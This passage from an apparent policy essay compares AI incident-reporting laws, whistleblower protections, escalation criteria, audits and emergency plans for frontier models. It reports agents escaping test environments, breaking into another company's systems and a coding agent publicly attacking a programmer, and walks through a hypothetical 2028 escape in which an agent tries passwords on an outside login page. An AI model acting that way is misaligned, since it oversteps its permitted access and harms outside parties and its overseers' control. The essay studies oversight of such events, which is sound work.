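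New York kept a better starting point for its reporting deadline. The 72 hours begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation. California's 15 days begin when the company "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument.

An incident reporting system that leaves out near misses loses most of the useful evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI is at all similar, a regulator that receives reports only of major harm will miss nearly every chance to prevent it.

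Aviation gets this information by protecting the people who report it. Since 1975, pilots and others have sent more than two million reports to a voluntary system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. The American rail regulator copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and guard technical details. Voluntary reports would still help with minor faults. For a few serious near misses, such as a model reaching a network it wasn't supposed to, requiring a report would be safer.

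### Protection for whistleblowers

A company may decide that an event doesn't qualify, or hide one that does, and then only an employee can reveal the mistake or concealment. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report.

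Under the law, employees who sue have to show only that their warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have punished them the same way without the warning.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found an escaped agent while repairing a server might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators removed contractors from the bill, which could leave out some of the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring into the company. The protections also don't cover telling a journalist, which is how Peter Buxtun finally exposed the Tuskegee study.

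New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, although the earlier text barred retaliation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois went further than either state on internal reporting channels. The simplest improvement would be to protect anyone who works on a frontier model, whoever pays them. Even a similar rule would not have helped Matthew Porteus, who learned of He Jiankui's plans as an outside adviser. Outside advisers need a confidential office to write to, such as the one WHO's committee proposed.

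### Deciding which incidents matter

Someone then has to sort the reports. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Put as questions, they are:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope, or do existing laws exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
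4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that officials should judge them together?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does that harm reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Would containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault other systems may share?

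There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed. This rule follows the International Health Regulations, which require governments to notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. Severe harm that crosses borders also leads to escalation, while a near miss usually leads to an alert.

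Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; AI-written fake news funded by Russian military intelligence; a pro-Kremlin network's attempt to plant propaganda in training data |
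| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework handled sudden, severe events such as the espionage campaign easily, but had more trouble with harm that builds up. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. No single image would have reached level 4, so the case escalated only because assessors could treat the images as one incident under the fourth question. Even then, neither this case nor the case of psychological harm scored above 3 in any one category of harm. The results therefore seem to have depended partly on the assessors'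 judgement.

Another weakness is that the framework excluded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A chatbot's developer may hold the only evidence that it was, so officials should be able to ask for the developer's records before they close such a case.

The ten incidents chosen by the framework's designers reveal some of its weaknesses but can't show how often it would be right. The designers recommend exercises with outside participants. The framework would probably have escalated the July breach at the third question, before anyone had worked out the damage. California's law, by contrast, counts a loss of control only if it has killed or injured someone. Gomez and colleagues found that most of the EU's definitions also require confirmed harm, and they found no binding AI rules anywhere that required companies to report near misses.

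### Powers to investigate and order changes

Reports and alerts achieve little if nobody can act on them. California's emergency office must review companies' reports and may pass them to other parts of government, and New York's office can write further rules. But no American agency has clear authority to stop an internal test, as the July breach showed.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) describes a stronger system, based on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biology. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could examine the model and the developer's documents, then order all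 relevant developers to fix the same weakness, including those that had not reported an incident.

This definition covers near misses without a long list of examples. If a company had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, a single escape would count as an incident. But the company writes the claims, so it could reduce the number of incidents by claiming very little. The agency would need the power to reject vague arguments. Ortega's proposal also starts at public release, though it accepts that companies could write such arguments for internal use too.

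Giving one agency all these powers could make companies less open with its investigators. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, and a separate regulator writes the rules. Wei and Heim think this separation makes companies more willing to cooperate. AI oversight could use the same separation, provided the regulator had to respond to the investigators' recommendations by a fixed date.

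### Emergency plans

A severe incident may leave no time to decide who is in charge. In February 2025 China added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to the list of emergencies in its national plan, which also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these stages to generative AI in guidelines with ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

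China can therefore fit AI into a system it already uses for floods and epidemics. But Zhang and colleagues consider its preparations for catastrophe underdeveloped, because the rules concentrate on harmful content and ordinary security problems. The guidelines are also written for companies that offer AI services, so they are poorly suited to experiments inside a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make safety frameworks compulsory.

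*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an emergency system for models that companies use internally, based on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Separate expert groups would cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft of models. Each group would have instructions ready, such as whom to call and when to cut a model off from the network. If a model crossed a declared danger level in a test, controls would tighten automatically.

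Mehta would also set routine precautions by a score:

risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that had an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.01 would score 9 × 10²³. If it escaped and its reach rose to 0.5, the score would be 50 times as high. A well-isolated model would thus rate as fairly safe until it escaped. Mehta partly deals with this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, and that minimum would have to be high enough to justify strict monitoring from the start.

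### Independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), three days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. That incident therefore did not prompt the law's audit requirement, which is the strictest check in any of the three state laws. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the law.

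Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and state officials can ask for the full version. An early draft of California's law, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

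MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise. The delay is reasonable because few people outside the companies can do this work. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. An annual audit is also too slow to stop a dangerous test. Its main use is to check whether the company reported what it should have and followed its own procedures.

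### A near miss in March 2028

Suppose a company in California is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. On the night of Monday 6 March 2028, one agent finds a misconfigured server, reaches the internet and tries passwords on another firm's login page. After 40 minutes a firewall cuts it off. Nobody is hurt and the agent steals nothing. An engineer finds the records the next morning.

The table compares the laws that states had passed by December 2026 with a system built from the proposals above. For simplicity, it leaves out the disputed European rules.

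| Date | Existing state laws | With pre-set triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | The engineer records a fault, and testing can continue | The escape automatically stops the test, and the company preserves its records |
| 8 March | No duty to report | The company notifies the agency within 24 hours |
| 10 March | New York's and Illinois's deadlines would fall today if the event qualified | The agency warns other developers without naming the company |
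| 22 March | California's deadline would fall today if the event qualified | Investigators find the same fault at two other companies, and the regulator orders all three to fix it |
| 5 April | Nothing further | Outside inspectors confirm the repairs, and testing resumes |
| Autumn | The auditor may or may not notice the fault | The auditor checks that the repairs are still in place |

The company might dispute the classification on 8 March. It could call the event a near miss because the firewall worked, while an official might call it a loss of control because the agent spent 40 minutes on the internet. The rule should therefore let the agency's duty officer decide within a day and let the company appeal afterwards, while the test remains stopped.

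A manager might also tell the engineer to record the escape as a routine configuration error. Under current California law, an engineer who worked on safety could warn the attorney general, but might struggle to show that such a brief escape posed a "specific and substantial danger". With a specific trigger, the engineer would only have to show that the agent reached the internet.

The whole process takes 30 days, whereas China took 27 months to bring its criminal ban into force. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the internet, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on 9 July. A 30-day process starting when the team noticed would have ended in late June and might have prevented the breach, but only if the team had reported what it saw.

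### Where the system could fail

Developers control most of the early evidence of dangers and have little reason to share it. Gomez and colleagues treat this as an argument for mandatory reporting. Regulators can also collect reports from more people. Wei and Heim describe how American agencies learn about pesticide injuries from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres. For AI, the equivalents would include victims, customers and the companies that rent out computing power. California and New York accept reports from the public, but the only reports their offices have to review are those from developers. Requiring them to review all credible reports would be an easy improvement, and giving inspectors direct access to a company's logs would be a stronger one.

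Companies also exploit unclear thresholds. When American rules were vague about which safety defect documents carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

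Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles for frontier AI and adding detail as regulators learn, because specific rules become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. That is good advice for safety work in general, but triggers need to be specific from the start. Whether a model reached an outside network is much harder to dispute than whether it posed a serious risk. Regulators could review the list of triggers every year to keep it current. They would also have to keep it short, because too many trivial reports could hide the important ones.

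People may ignore a trigger when it goes off, as OpenAI's staff did with their early warnings. A company can also change the trigger. California lets a developer change its safety framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Mehta proposes naming the responders in advance, making them independent of the laboratory and tightening controls automatically. Requiring a named person's written approval to restart a stopped test would also help, because carelessness would then cause a delay rather than a disaster. Regular drills would show whether staff recognise the alarm, but after too many false alarms they could still start approving restarts without checking.

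Being honest about a failure can expose a company to bad publicity and to lawsuits such as California's, which relies on a failure that OpenAI admitted. Fear of lawsuits also discourages doctors from reporting incidents. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

California and New York keep incident reports out of their public records and will publish anonymous annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. So few companies work at the frontier that readers may still guess which one a summary describes. The European code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

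Complete protection would go too far, because fear of exposure can also make companies careful. Wei and Heim cite research that found 10.1% fewer identity theft complaints where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. A sensible compromise would waive penalties for near misses that a company reports promptly and fully, and punish concealment heavily. Victims of actual harm should still be able to sue, and the agency could publish the details of a near miss once every affected company had fixed the fault.
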